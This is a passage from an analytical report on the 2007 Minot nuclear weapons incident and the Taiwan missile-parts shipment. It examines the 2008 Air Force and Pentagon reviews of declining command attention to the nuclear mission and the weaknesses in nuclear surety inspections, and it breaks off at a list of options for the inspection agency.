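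### The missile parts sent to Taiwan

The shipment to Taiwan began with a similar failure to look inside. In March 2005, F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming sent four surplus forward sections from Minuteman III missiles to a depot at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. A forward section arms and fuzes a nuclear warhead. It contains no explosives or nuclear material, but it is classified. Spencer and colleagues describe what followed:

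1. Staff at Warren put the paperwork inside the packaging but did not mark the outside properly.
2. Warehouse staff at Hill neither opened the packaging nor returned a receipt, and nobody at Warren chased the missing receipt.
3. A later scan of the barcode failed. Warehouse staff chose a stock number using the hazard classification, and the number they picked was for a helicopter battery.
4. Taiwan had ordered helicopter batteries, and in 2006 the depot sent it the forward sections instead.

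The missile components arrived in Taiwan in October and November 2006, according to *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (Donald, 2008). The US logistics agency received a report of the discrepancy in January 2007, but officials did not recover the parts until March 2008.

Donald traced part of the problem to a 1995 decision to close an Air Force logistics center in San Antonio. Its nuclear weapons directorate had managed such parts through a specialized, centrally controlled system. After the closure, the Air Force dispersed the work, gave up the dedicated warehouses and managed the forward sections like general supplies. Gates said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008) that the general supply system was designed for large quantities of typically low-value goods, and that "mistakes do occur".

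The staff also broke the rules of the ordinary system, so the reorganization was only part of the cause. The problem went beyond this shipment. Donald's team learned of another forward section stored under the number of a different battery, and the Air Force could not give an exact count of its forward sections.

Donald concluded that the two incidents both stemmed from "the gradual erosion of nuclear standards" and poor oversight by Air Force leaders. Gates said the Taiwan incident convinced him that the problems went well beyond the flight.

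Donald's team also found poor control of parts at three missile bases and little involvement by officers in maintenance. The Defense Science Board, by contrast, thought the missile wings had kept their focus, and Raaberg saw no comparable erosion in the missile wing at Minot. The wings may have concentrated on keeping their missiles ready to launch and paid less attention to spare parts.

Money may have mattered more here, too. In 2006 the command responsible for the missiles cut its main engineering support contract by a fifth without a detailed review of the risks. The contrast between bomber and missile wings is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that lost attention caused the decline independently of money.

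### What an accident investigation can show

Investigators are often good at establishing what happened. Raaberg could compare what people told him with security logs, camera images and maintenance records. He could conclude, without deciding which sergeant was more honest, that 22 minutes was too short for a complete check of five pylons.

The investigator had a harder time finding out why people acted as they did, because his investigation could lead to punishment and several important witnesses exercised their right to remain silent. An inquiry with a guarantee that no one would be punished might have revealed more about how the shortcuts began, but it would have been less useful to a commander who had to decide whom to discipline.

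Investigators also tend to find causes at the level they set out to examine. Raaberg, working for the command that owned both wings, concluded that the failure occurred "at the wing level and below" and that there had been no visible warning. The Defense Science Board, asked to find systemic causes, traced the problem back more than a decade. Senator John Warner noted in his statement at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that descriptions of an isolated incident and of long-term decline seemed to conflict. Both can be true if the shortcuts were common but live pylons rarely ended up on the wrong schedule.

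In June 2007, a two-person handling crew at Minot failed a surprise test of the storage check. One of the two was a sergeant on the team that removed G2203 two months later. In hindsight the failure looks like an obvious warning, and Raaberg called it the only "sliver of a trend" he had found. Whether it should have alarmed anyone at the time depends on how many other people failed similar tests and never had an accident.

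Claims about what would have prevented the flight are uncertain for the same reason. Spencer and colleagues point out that nobody can go back, change a decision and see what happens, so historical explanations depend on logic and expert judgment. Raaberg, for example, thought that Minot's own aircrews would have caught the warheads and that Barksdale's maintenance staff would have caught the scheduling error. This is plausible, since Minot had trained its aircrews specifically to check ferry missiles and Barksdale's maintenance staff all worked from one schedule.

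The Defense Science Board's conversations with other crews suggest that others besides the people who made this mistake were confused about the rules. But those crews spoke after the flight, when everyone knew which steps had mattered. Storage logs from earlier, ordinary moves would be better evidence, because nobody wrote them with the accident in mind. They could show whether crews usually took 45 minutes or whether 22 minutes had become normal.

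## Reviews of how command attention left the nuclear mission

Raaberg traced the causes of the flight only to wing level and below. Four reviews published in 2008 examined the higher headquarters that should have noticed the bomber force's safeguards weakening. The reviewers agreed that senior people had largely stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons, but disagreed about how serious this was and what to do about it.

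### How the reviewers worked

The Defense Science Board panel had eleven members, six of them retired generals or admirals. It finished gathering evidence in December 2007, less than four months after the flight. Its members met officials from the nuclear offices of the Pentagon, the Air Force and the Navy, as well as the commanders of both bomb wings and two missile wings. They also interviewed loading crews, weapons handlers and aircrews at Minot and Barksdale.

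Peyer's team drew on the widest range of sources for the US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident*. It interviewed 822 people, visited 29 locations, met 54 organizations and reviewed more than 250 books, papers and other documents.

Schlesinger's group spent three months on its first *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008), which covered the Air Force. The report lists 23 interviews, none with anyone below colonel, though members also heard from more junior people on visits to six bases. It includes many remarks from those bases without naming the speakers, so a complaint about promotions, for example, could have come from one officer or from dozens. For the second report, on the whole Defense Department, the group visited places including a missile submarine base in Georgia and NATO and US headquarters in Europe.

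### Ranks in 1990 and 2007

The Board's main evidence was a comparison of level of focus in 1990 and 2007 across eight organizations.

| Organization | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary's office | Assistant to the secretary, reporting directly to him | Deputy to an assistant who had several missions and reported to an undersecretary |
| Pentagon policy office | Deputy assistant secretary | Mid-level civilian director |
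| Joint Staff | Two-star officer | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force headquarters staff | Two-star general | Colonel |
| Navy headquarters staff | One-star admiral | Mid-level civilian |
| Joint command for nuclear forces | Four-star general | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force command for bombers | Four-star general | Colonel |
| Air forces that held the bombers | Two three-star generals | One three-star general with several other missions |

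The table has some flaws. Its two four-star generals are the same man, because the head of Strategic Air Command held both jobs. The three-star general in the last row had so many other duties in 2007 that he doesn't meet the Board's definition. Elsewhere in its findings, the Board says that the most senior officer working on nuclear weapons at Strategic Command was one rank below colonel. With these flaws corrected, the table would still show a decline almost everywhere.

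Schlesinger's task force also found signs of inattention in the Pentagon. About 40 offices dealt with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, but the task force could not find one responsible for the whole nuclear mission. The post of assistant to the secretary had twice been vacant for long periods in the previous decade.

Rank is easy to raise again, so a higher rank is only limited evidence of a repair. In 2007 the Air Force created a two-star director of nuclear operations at its headquarters, and by the Board's measure it had recovered its 1990 level of focus. But Donald found, as Schlesinger's group recounts, that this general had no authority to direct nuclear programs and could not speak with authority on nuclear standards.

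### How reasonable changes added up

The Board listed eight changes behind the decline:

1. The Cold War ended and the Soviet Union collapsed.
2. The United States reduced its nuclear forces.
3. The Pentagon, the Joint Staff, Strategic Command and the Air Force each spread nuclear work across more offices.
4. The Air Force abolished Strategic Air Command.
5. Strategic Command and the bomber force took on more non-nuclear missions.
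6. Repeated drives to shrink headquarters left offices competing for people.
7. The Pentagon had no significant program to modernize the nuclear forces.
8. One military operation after another needed aircraft and crews.

The Board thought that there were good reasons for most of these changes and that some were clearly good. It criticized their combined effect, which nobody seems to have assessed.

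The history of 8th Air Force shows how a command could lose its focus on the nuclear mission. The Air Force had learned that a command full of fighter pilots has trouble attending to anything but fighters, so it had already moved transport aircraft and special operations forces out of such commands. When it gave the bombers to Air Combat Command in 1992, it tried to protect them from the same neglect by putting them under 8th Air Force, a bomber organization since the Second World War.

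The Air Force then gradually weakened this safeguard. It gave 8th Air Force several non-nuclear missions and cut its headquarters staff. In the Air Force component that served Strategic Command, 13 of 31 posts were vacant. To reduce staffing further, the service moved responsibility for bomber operations, training and maintenance from 8th Air Force up to Air Combat Command, where the most senior person working mainly on nuclear weapons was a colonel. Strategic Command controlled no B-52s, although some people assumed it was overseeing the bombers, and it had spread its own nuclear work across 24 offices.

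By 2007 no headquarters above the wings was focused on the bombers' nuclear mission. As with the crews' checks on the flight line, any one headquarters could probably have turned to other work safely if the others had stayed focused on the nuclear mission.

Schlesinger's group described the decline as five trends:

- The Air Force placed nuclear missions inside organizations that mainly did other things.
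- It put overwhelming emphasis on conventional operations.
- It lowered the ranks of the people whose daily business was nuclear weapons.
- It came to value the mission, and the people who performed it, less.
- It had no single command to argue for nuclear money and staff.

The last of these is partly a diagnosis and partly an argument for the remedy the group wanted. A similar list in the body of the report has a shortage of experienced people in its place.

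The group also blamed individuals more than the Board did. It said that Air Force leaders had failed to shift priorities and had not foreseen the consequences of their decisions. Some of those leaders had meant to downgrade the mission. General Merrill McPeak, the Chief of Staff, said in 1991 that having missiles, bombers and submarines was "overinsurance", and in 1993 he called the B-52 a "sunset system".

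This looks like an open decision that nuclear weapons mattered less to national strategy, and there was a case for it. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and the commander of Strategic Air Command had admitted that his organization was not ready for the conventional war it had just fought in the Gulf. But there is no sign that anyone decided crews could handle the weapons less carefully. The smaller force was also harder to look after than its size suggests. The United States planned to cut its deployed strategic warheads by about three-quarters between the late 1980s and 2012, but the Air Force only went from 20 types of nuclear aircraft, missile and warhead to 13.

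### The measures behind the verdict

B-52 crews estimated that nuclear duties took 5 to 20 percent of their time. This is the most direct measure of attention, but they gave the estimate from memory after the flight. Changes in training are harder to dispute. In 1992 each bomber crew flew twelve training missions, ten of them nuclear, according to Schlesinger's group. By the time of the Board's review, the course for new B-52 crews had no nuclear flights. It had one nuclear simulator session, and the instructors were not qualified for the nuclear role themselves. A new crew could spend 120 days on Guam with conventional weapons before it qualified to use nuclear ones.

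This affected how people saw the work. An experienced B-52 commander told the Board that the nuclear mission was about procedures, while the conventional mission was about results. Most people handling bomber weapons had never served on nuclear alert, when armed aircraft stand ready to take off. For them, moving a nuclear weapon mostly meant taking it out for an exercise and putting it back.

The exercises had shrunk too. Schlesinger's group found that the Air Force had not run a large end-to-end exercise of its whole nuclear capability since Bulwark Bronze in 1995. Peyer's team found that the bombers' nuclear exercises fell short of the Air Force's current requirements in both frequency and scale. The second finding is better evidence of drift because the service was missing its own standard, whereas the first could mean that it needed less practice after the Cold War.

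The staff shortages also grew out of reasonable decisions. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Air Force let people volunteer online for a year overseas without asking their commander, and it showed promotion boards who had deployed. It usually didn't replace volunteers while they were away, but their home units' records still listed their posts as filled, so a nuclear wing could lose many of its mechanics and still appear fully staffed. In 2008, one bomb wing had only about two-thirds of its authorized crew chiefs and had to skip a fifth of its training flights.

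Nuclear experience also seemed to hurt careers. Between 2000 and 2007, promotion rates for bomber navigators with nuclear experience were 4 to 14 percent below the Air Force average, depending on rank, and 1 to 14 percent below those of colleagues without it. The task force offered this only as an example and did not say how many officers the figures covered. Stronger navigators may have chosen conventional work because it offered more action. Either way, ambitious officers had reason to avoid the nuclear mission. As early as 1998, an Air Force study had recorded their belief that it held them back.

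The largest figure, a 65 percent cut in the strategic forces budget, is probably the least informative. It doesn't show how much less the Air Force spent on looking after the weapons it kept, because the arsenal was shrinking at roughly the same pace and the budget category often included non-nuclear items. Some of the 1990 money also presumably went to new weapons that the Air Force later cancelled or cut back. Some of the task force's smaller figures are better evidence. One munitions unit, for example, went from 94 authorized nuclear maintenance posts to 33. Part of that cut followed the retirement of a weapon, but the Air Force's own manpower agency later concluded that the cut had gone too far.

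### The warnings of 1995, 1998 and 2006

The Board reprinted parts of three reports written before the flight. It did this to answer the objection that a pattern of decline is easy to find after something has gone wrong.

The first review came in 1995 from the Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety, the Board panel's predecessor. The committee found bomber units still proud and highly competent, but warned that their pool of experience would not last unless someone deliberately renewed it. It also warned that if the command paid less attention to the nuclear mission, crews and commanders would come to take it less seriously too, as newcomers replaced the people who had grown up with it.

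In the second warning, the Defense Science Board (1998) said that attention to the nuclear mission at Air Force headquarters and Air Combat Command had fallen steeply as soon as the Cold War ended, and that many officers no longer saw a nuclear career as promising. The panel still rated the expertise of operating units highly. The Air Force had already set up a directorate to restore attention, but had also assigned it to counter other countries' weapons programs.

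By 2006 a third panel had judged senior Pentagon attention to the nuclear mission "minimal at best" and noted that Air Force headquarters had no office with "nuclear" in its title. The Federation of American Scientists (2006), a private group that follows nuclear policy, quoted the panel's conclusion that the existing organization could not meet the nation's "minimum needs".

Senior leaders apparently received each report well but made few lasting changes. The Air Force's own reviewers acknowledged that many of their observations had already appeared in studies from the previous 15 years.

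The 1995 warning is the most impressive because it predicted that headquarters would lose interest first and that the units would follow as experienced people left. According to the reports, the decline happened in that order. Headquarters attention had dropped by 1995, the units were still good in 1998, and by 2007 aircrews at the same base disagreed about what a basic check required. If this is typical, an organization could keep performing well for perhaps a decade after its leaders stop paying attention.

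But the warnings are somewhat weaker than they look. The Board already knew about the flight when it chose the excerpts. The excerpt it dated to 1995 mentions inspections resuming in March 1996, so at least part of the text is later than that date. The panels also shared members. According to the Snake River Alliance's *Panel Seeks Consensus On U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, Welch and John Foster, a former head of a nuclear weapons laboratory, co-chaired the 2006 study. Both served on the 2008 panel that cited it.

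The warnings also came alongside many others. The 2006 panel complained that the country was behind on checking its stockpile, dismantling old weapons and replacing aging ones. Earlier that year, another Board panel had warned that the US could lose the skills to build strategic missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2006). At the time, the Federation of American Scientists' *Entrenched Views of the Defense Science Board* accused the 2006 panel of setting up straw men.

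The 2008 reviewers' diagnosis predates the flight, though it probably seemed much clearer afterwards. None of the excerpts predicted that a bomb wing would lose track of its warheads, and a defense secretary who read them all before the flight could reasonably have thought the nuclear community was just asking for more money, as it often did.

### The Air Force's verdict on itself

Peyer's team concluded that the Air Force's nuclear surety was "sound, but needs strengthening" and that its nuclear organization "works despite being fragmented". Seven months later, Schlesinger's group called the decline in the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission "unambiguous, dramatic, and unacceptable".

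The two groups largely agreed on the facts. The Blue Ribbon Review's 36 observations include falling expertise, confusing instructions, scattered responsibility, old equipment, too few exercises and almost no teaching about nuclear weapons in military schools. Schlesinger's group also reported all of these. The Air Force team was no less informed, since it had spoken to far more people.

The groups may have differed partly because they had different comparisons in mind. An arrangement can be sound in that it usually works, yet fall well short of a zero-defects standard or of the Cold War force. But an organization judging itself also has reasons to prefer the kinder word. Only five months after the flight, Peyer's team even described the accountability of nuclear weapons as sound. The missile parts in Taiwan were discovered the next month. They weren't weapons, so the discovery did not strictly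 contradict the finding, but it made the finding look complacent.

The outside task force encountered this reluctance itself. Some officers it met still denied that there was a systemic problem. While the task force was working, the Air Force mishandled some missile code components, and no Air Force leader mentioned this to the task force, even in private. Its members learned about it from the press.

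The Blue Ribbon Review's detailed observations in February 2008 described most of the problems that the outsiders later described, but someone who read only its headline conclusion could have missed how serious they were.

### The Navy as a comparison

The Navy also went through the end of the Cold War, under the same presidents and defense secretaries as the Air Force. If these conditions alone explained the Air Force's decline, the Navy's nuclear force should have declined too.

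Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* reports that Schlesinger's task force found the Navy had kept its commitment to the nuclear mission, with what Schlesinger called "some fraying around the edges". He attributed the Navy's commitment to its having kept the mission within a single organization. According to the task force, both the Air Force and Navy nuclear forces believed that the president and the defense secretary did not care about them. This belief had damaged morale in the Air Force units, while submariners added "but we do". After visiting one submarine crew, Welch reported that its commanders' commitment kept everyone motivated.

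The Board's table shows that the Navy's headquarters staff had lost about as much interest in the nuclear mission as the Air Force's. But attention survived closer to the weapons, in Strategic Systems Programs, an office led by a rear admiral that still managed the submarines' missiles and the technical rules for them. Its organization had changed little since 1957, according to the 2006 panel. This suggests that losing attention does the most damage in the organizations that own the equipment and write the procedures, and that a force can survive some indifference at the very top.

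The Navy also provides a comparison within one service. Besides its ballistic missiles, it had a nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, meant for attack submarines that had many other missions. The defense secretary had ordered the Navy to maintain this weapon until it had a replacement. But the Navy planned no long-term funding to sustain it, and the task force found nobody in the Navy or on the Joint Staff who argued for it. When Donald reviewed the Navy in August 2008, he found significant problems with the program's resources and management that the program's own office had missed in a self-assessment.

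The Navy looked after nuclear weapons when they were a crew's whole job but neglected them when they were a secondary duty, much as the Air Force had neglected those on its bombers. But Navy leaders saw no military need for the nuclear Tomahawk, so their neglect of it was closer to quiet resistance than to drift. Schlesinger's group thought the services had "perfected the art of starving a capability" that they wanted to drop.

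The comparison with the bombers is also imperfect. Peyer's team objected that the Air Force's nuclear forces were too large and varied to compare directly with the Navy's. The Navy had one type of ballistic missile on one class of submarine, and commanders in Afghanistan were not requesting those submarines. The Navy had both a well-designed organization and no competing demands, so it is unclear from its record which of the two protected it. Much of the evidence also comes from people with Navy careers, including Donald. He found ten areas in need of significant improvement, so he was not simply favoring his own service.

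The land-based missile force shows the danger of relying too much on having a single mission. Its crews had only one, but the Air Force was not producing enough experienced people to lead them. The Board had found the force's wings tightly focused. Months later, Schlesinger's group found that one wing could fill none of its four posts for majors in missile maintenance. For years the Air Force had moved many young missile officers into space jobs after their first tour, and most stayed there.

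### Rival plans for repair

The Board considered putting all the Air Force's nuclear forces into one numbered air force, the level of organization between a wing and a major command. It decided against this because that much restructuring would have unintended effects and might delay the fixes. Instead, it wanted to give the staff at each headquarters a reason to think about the bombers every day.

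The Board proposed that the B-52 squadrons take turns being assigned fully to the nuclear mission, under the operational control of the Air Force's component at Strategic Command. That component and its parent headquarters would then be responsible for bombers of their own. The Board also wanted generals or admirals in charge of nuclear offices on the main military staffs, a new assistant secretary of defense, and a technical organization modeled on the Navy's Strategic Systems Programs.

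Schlesinger's group proposed a larger change: turning Air Force Space Command into a new Air Force Strategic Command with all the bombers and land-based missiles. Within it, 8th Air Force would have only bombers. The group did not want to recreate Strategic Air Command, but thought that smaller changes would leave some of the main causes in place. Air Force leaders at first preferred to work within the existing commands.

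The Board had the better argument about the short term, because reorganization had caused much of the trouble and another one would take up the time of the people who were supposed to repair procedures. Schlesinger's group had a better answer about who would defend the mission ten years later. A squadron on rotation gets attention during its turn, but no four-star general argues for it when the Air Force divides up money and people.

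However, the proposed command had a weakness because, unlike a ballistic-missile submarine, it would have had more than one mission. It would have been responsible for every nuclear bomber and land-based missile in the country, but it would also have kept the space mission that had been drawing officers away from missiles, and its bombers would still have gone to conventional wars.

The Air Force chose to create a new major command after all, Air Force Global Strike Command, along with a headquarters office solely for nuclear matters and a senior oversight board. According to the task force's second report, by December 2008 the Air Force had started to act on 30 of the 33 recommendations in the first. The ones it did not adopt would have kept key nuclear staff from deploying elsewhere. It planned to authorize more posts instead. The Air Force was apparently more willing to reorganize than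 to refuse commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan particular people.

### Fixing safety or promoting the weapons

Hans Kristensen, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *The Minot Investigations*, called the flight "a gift sent from heaven" for people who wanted to revive the nuclear mission. He accepted that Schlesinger's second report contained many reasonable recommendations about managing nuclear weapons. But he thought others, such as replacing the nuclear Tomahawk and the air-launched cruise missile or keeping US nuclear bombs in Europe, had little to do with safety.

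Kristensen blamed the task force's instructions. Gates had asked it to restore confidence in the handling of the weapons, and also to strengthen international understanding of the US deterrent's credibility. The second request invited advocacy. Kristensen also explained the decline more simply, saying that nuclear weapons had become less important to American security and the military had adjusted.

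He was right about the recommendations for new weapons. The flight is no evidence that the Navy needs another nuclear cruise missile. Adding a weapon the Navy doesn't want might even create another neglected side mission.

In one example directly about safety, Kristensen wrote that the Blue Ribbon Review had found that nuclear sites in Europe needed considerable extra resources to meet Pentagon security standards. Before the end of the year, Schlesinger's group declared that the security of the bombs there met or exceeded American and NATO standards. Security may have improved in between, but the group wanted to keep the bombs in Europe, so it had a reason to judge their security favorably.

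The objection does much less to weaken the case that attention had fallen. People can check the empty posts, the missing training flights and the mechanics who were overseas but still on the rolls, whatever they think of nuclear deterrence. The Board had anticipated the dispute, and argued that the country would keep its large stockpile for a long time and that this alone was enough reason to look after it carefully. Kristensen's own explanation is consistent with that argument, because nuclear weapons could matter less to strategy while each remaining warhead stayed as dangerous as before.

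His criticism does point to an option that the reviewers largely passed over, which was to give the nuclear mission to fewer units. The reviewers saw that people were taking less care over a mission their leaders no longer valued, and proposed to make the leaders value it again, with more generals, money and promotions. But the Air Force had already taken the mission away from the B-1 bomber, which it modified in the 1990s so that the aircraft could no longer carry nuclear weapons. B-1 crews could then concentrate on conventional war without neglecting a nuclear mission.

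## What nuclear inspections caught and missed

When headquarters stopped paying close attention to the bomb wings, inspectors should still have noticed the decline. They regularly visited every nuclear unit and watched crews do the tasks that went wrong in August 2007. But they usually gave Minot favorable reports, as Senator Bill Nelson pointed out at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the flight. Darnell, answering for the Air Force, called this a valid criticism.

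### Who inspected what

| Inspection | Who ran it | What it tested | Interval in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety inspection | Each major command's inspector general | Whether a unit followed the rules for maintaining, storing, guarding and moving the weapons | At most 18 months |
| Readiness inspection | The major command | Whether a unit could carry out its nuclear mission in wartime | 36 months or five years, depending on the source |
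| Independent inspection | The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, on behalf of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Much the same things as a surety inspection | Five years |

A surety inspection had only two possible ratings, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Inspecting a bomber or missile base typically took 65 to 80 inspectors six to eight days. Commanders relied on a satisfactory rating to certify a unit for nuclear operations.

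The independent inspectors usually came during a surety inspection and watched the same crews do the same tasks. They wrote their own report, but only the Air Force team's rating counted.

The two main sources give different intervals between readiness inspections. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) gives 36 months for the bomber wings, while Schlesinger's task force gives five years. Both are probably right, because the task force was citing an Air Force-wide limit and the Board was describing one command's schedule. The task force recommended shortening the interval to 36 months, but the Board thought 36 months was too long and wanted 18.

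### Pass rates from 1988 to 2008

Schlesinger's task force published a chart of the Air Force's surety inspections, using figures that Air Combat Command's inspector general supplied in July 2008. Grouped into periods, they look like this:

| Period | Inspections | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1991 | 149 | 126 | 85% |
| 1992–1998 | 153 | 130 | 85% |
| 1999–2005 | 104 | 77 | 74% |
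| 2006–2007 | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| 2008 (to July) | 16 | 13 | 81% |

The chart has 21 pairs of numbers for 21 years, so its only two perfect scores, both nine out of nine, fall in fiscal 2006 and 2007. The Washington Times (2009) also reported that units passed all 18 inspections in those two years. Fiscal 2007 ended a month after the flight, so the Air Force's nuclear units had their best inspection results in two decades just before it.

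The task force wrote of the pass rates that "something is clearly wrong," though it did not say exactly what. Some of the variation could be luck, because there were few inspections by then. Five of ten units passed in 2003, 14 of 15 in 2004 and 11 of 16 in 2005. If every inspection had an 82 percent chance of a pass, the average for 1988 to 2005, 18 in a row would still pass about 3 percent of the time. People also picked out this run only after they knew about the flight.

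A high pass rate can mean good units or lenient inspectors. In the last years of Strategic Air Command, which later reviewers treated as the model, units failed roughly one inspection in six or seven. The bomber and missile units of 2007 are unlikely to have been better. Between 2003 and 2007, the pass rate rose from half of inspections to all of them, while the average nuclear experience of the Air Force's inspectors fell from 8.5 years to 4.9. This would fit with less experienced inspectors finding fewer problems, but a handful of inspections a year is too few to prove it.

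After the flight, inspectors failed units that had probably not become worse since 2007. The Washington Times reported that five units failed in 2008, including all three missile wings. An Air Force spokeswoman said that the inspections had become more rigorous and that the last two failures involved "administrative and paperwork issues". The chart also shows five failures in both 2003 and 2005, when there were fewer inspections.

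Outsiders can no longer track the pass rate because in 2017 the Air Force began classifying inspection grades, whether pass or fail, to avoid revealing weaknesses to adversaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections* notes that the results had been public for decades without any reported harm to national security. The pass rate was a poor measure of how safely units handled weapons, but outsiders had few other measures.

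### The lost custody procedure

The Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs asked Welch's panel to assess the inspection system in July 2007, a month before the flight. A senior official therefore had doubts about the inspections before the accident. The panel put the study aside to investigate the flight, so its findings had the benefit of hindsight.

Inspectors had regularly examined every stage at which the checks failed, from the storage building to the aircrew's acceptance of the weapons. Yet the Defense Science Board found no mention in the inspection reports of the shortcuts that had become common at those stages. No surety inspection had led anyone to question why crews no longer signed for bomber weapons at each handover.

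Inspectors could have missed the custody change even if they had done their job well. A surety inspection compares what a unit does with what the rules require, and the rules no longer required crews to sign for bomber weapons. An inspector would have had to remember the old procedure or ask what had replaced it. Someone with five years of nuclear experience in 2007 may never have seen a crew sign for a bomber weapon.

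Other shortcuts did break written rules, such as hitching up the tow vehicle during the storage check. Inspectors presumably didn't see this because crews followed the checklist when inspectors were watching. Better inspectors might have caught the missing signatures, but catching the shortcut would have required evidence of what crews did on days without an inspection.

Inspections may also not have covered this kind of flight. Peyer told the Senate Armed Services Committee that surety and readiness inspections both covered moving weapons to combat aircraft, but that only surety inspections covered peacetime transport, for example by cargo plane. Neither description clearly includes a bomber carrying missiles that everyone believes are inert.

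Raaberg defended the inspection system in his written answers to the senators. He had reviewed inspections back to 1996 and found some noncompliance, which units generally corrected during the inspection or soon after, but nothing that pointed to the flight. He argued that surety inspections test whether one unit complies with the standards and do not assess the whole nuclear force or changes in Air Force culture. He also credited them with keeping airmen focused on nuclear work.

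That is a reasonable account of what the inspections were for, and they may well have slowed the decline. But the account does not identify who was supposed to notice when many units drifted in the same direction.

### Twenty passes out of 21

After the flight, the Air Force ordered limited surety inspections of every nuclear-capable unit, on top of those already scheduled. Between September 2007 and April 2008, inspectors completed 21 inspections and rated 20 of the units satisfactory. The independent inspectors who took part judged five units unsatisfactory, but the official ratings did not reflect their findings.

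The Board thought that 20 passes out of 21 would have been hard to believe even when the Air Force was paying the most attention to nuclear weapons. This is slightly overstated, since the task force's chart shows 17 passes out of 18 in fiscal 1998. The good result could also have innocent explanations, because nuclear units had just stopped normal work for extra training and many of the inspections covered less than usual.

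The five dissenting judgments are better evidence. If the independent inspectors were satisfied with the other 16 units, their pass rate was 76 percent, close to the Air Force's own rate from 1999 to 2005. The inspectors may have been too strict, and the Board did not publish what they found at each base. But their agency had less at stake in the ratings than the commands, which were grading their own units. The inspectors' judgments are also consistent with the confusion that the Board's members found among bomber crews after the flight.

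The exact count is slightly uncertain. The Board lists no missile wing failures during this period, but The Washington Times reported that Minot's missile wing failed a surety inspection in January 2008.

Such disagreements were not new. The Board said the arrangement had existed for years, and that settling them afterwards never changed a unit's rating. In its Blue Ribbon Review, the US Air Force (2008) acknowledged the dispute but described it as a disagreement over standardization that was harming relations with the agency. The Air Force could instead have asked why outsiders kept finding more faults than its own inspectors did.

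### Why problems stayed hidden

Welch told the senators that the inspectors had done their assigned work to their leaders' apparent satisfaction, but that there was no commitment to make inspections demanding enough to uncover problems. The inspectors belonged to the same organization as the crews, and the shift of attention to other missions affected them too.

The Air Force scheduled surety inspections up to 18 months ahead, so units knew well in advance that inspectors were coming. Commanders could pick their best people and equipment, and could often negotiate the dates. Peyer's team found that many units did this. Raaberg saw no evidence of it in the inspections he reviewed, but old inspection reports would be unlikely to record how commanders chose their crews.

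Suppose a third of a wing's crews skip the storage check on a normal day. If an inspector watched three randomly chosen crews behaving as usual, there would be about a 70 percent chance of seeing at least one skip it. If the commander chooses three careful crews each time, even repeated inspections won't reveal the problem.

The Air Force gave units 72 hours' notice of even its "no-notice" inspections, whereas Strategic Air Command had given less than an hour. In 72 hours a unit could at least change which crews were on duty, though some in the Air Force argued that it could do little to prepare. Squadron, group and wing leaders split almost evenly when Peyer's team asked whether inspection results showed what a unit could really do. Many of the doubters suggested unannounced inspections. The Blue Ribbon Review recommended limited or no notice, and Schlesinger's task force wanted none.

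Surprise would have helped, but crews can still see an inspector who arrives without warning. Storage logs from ordinary days don't have that problem.

Inspections had also become less realistic. Under Strategic Air Command, units had a readiness inspection every 18 months. A unit had to prepare its whole force against the clock, then take off, refuel, navigate to a target and carry out a scored simulated attack. Bomber units had no readiness inspections from 1992 to 1996. Air Combat Command restarted them after the predecessor of the Defense Science Board panel complained to the command's commander in 1995, but only every 36 months and on a smaller scale. The Board wrote in its report on the flight that some of these inspections involved preparing a single aircraft, but in its later study of inspections it wrote that a full squadron was normal.

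To fill the longer gaps, the command added weapons loading and emergency exercises to its surety inspections, but without time limits. The Board concluded that this served the purposes of neither inspection. Surety inspectors could give less attention to technical work, and commanders could believe that a unit's performance had been tested when nobody had tested it under pressure.

Schlesinger's group likewise found that inspectors looked at segments of the work and never at a unit's whole capability. This can miss how groups rely on one another. For example, a tow crew that trusts the storage crew's check looks fine as long as the storage crew does that check properly for the inspectors.

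The rules were often too vague to inspect against. In the early 1990s the Air Force replaced its regulations with "instructions", and the manuals increasingly described what to do without explaining how. Inspectors and units complained widely about this to the Defense Science Board. Inspectors argued with work supervisors and with one another about what a rule meant. Each major command also applied the criteria in its own way, according to the Blue Ribbon Review. Inspectors saw these ambiguities in the field, but headquarters staff wrote the procedures without asking them.

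Inspectors needed no formal qualifications to join a team, and the Air Force had no training course for them. The only available course, run by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, took its first class in April 2008. Commands borrowed as much as half of a typical team from other organizations. The Air Force was supposed to hold a conference every six months to review how it conducted inspections, but had held only one in two years.

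When inspectors did find something serious, senior leaders often didn't hear about it. Pentagon directives named the senior officials responsible for nuclear surety, but people at much lower levels read the reports and passed problems up case by case. The independent inspections were meant to show the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs how nuclear units were changing over time. Each unit had one every five years, a schedule that had suited a force with many similar units. With only three bomber wings and three missile wings left, it produced little more than one wing inspection a year, too few to show much of a trend.

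### The Board's principles

The Board's first principle was that a unit has to inspect itself. Its commander should understand its condition better than anyone, through the unit's own checks and exercises, which no outside inspection can replace. If senior commanders learn about a unit mainly from inspectors, the system has already failed. The evidence from Minot partly supports this. The only specific warning Raaberg found came from the surprise test in June 2007, and no scheduled inspection produced a similar one.

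The inspectors' job is then to confirm or reject the commander's assessment. The Board did not want them to teach or mentor during an inspection, because this confuses everyone about their role and can produce "inappropriate empathy". An inspector who has spent three days helping a crew will find it harder to fail them.

Units still need help, and the Board wanted it to come from headquarters experts on separate, ungraded visits. The Air Force already had such visits, but many units saw them as one more inspection. One squadron commander told Schlesinger's group that he had expected a visiting team to tell him whether his unit was ready, but the team's leader asked him instead.

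Finally, somebody should inspect the inspectors. The Board considered four options for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency:

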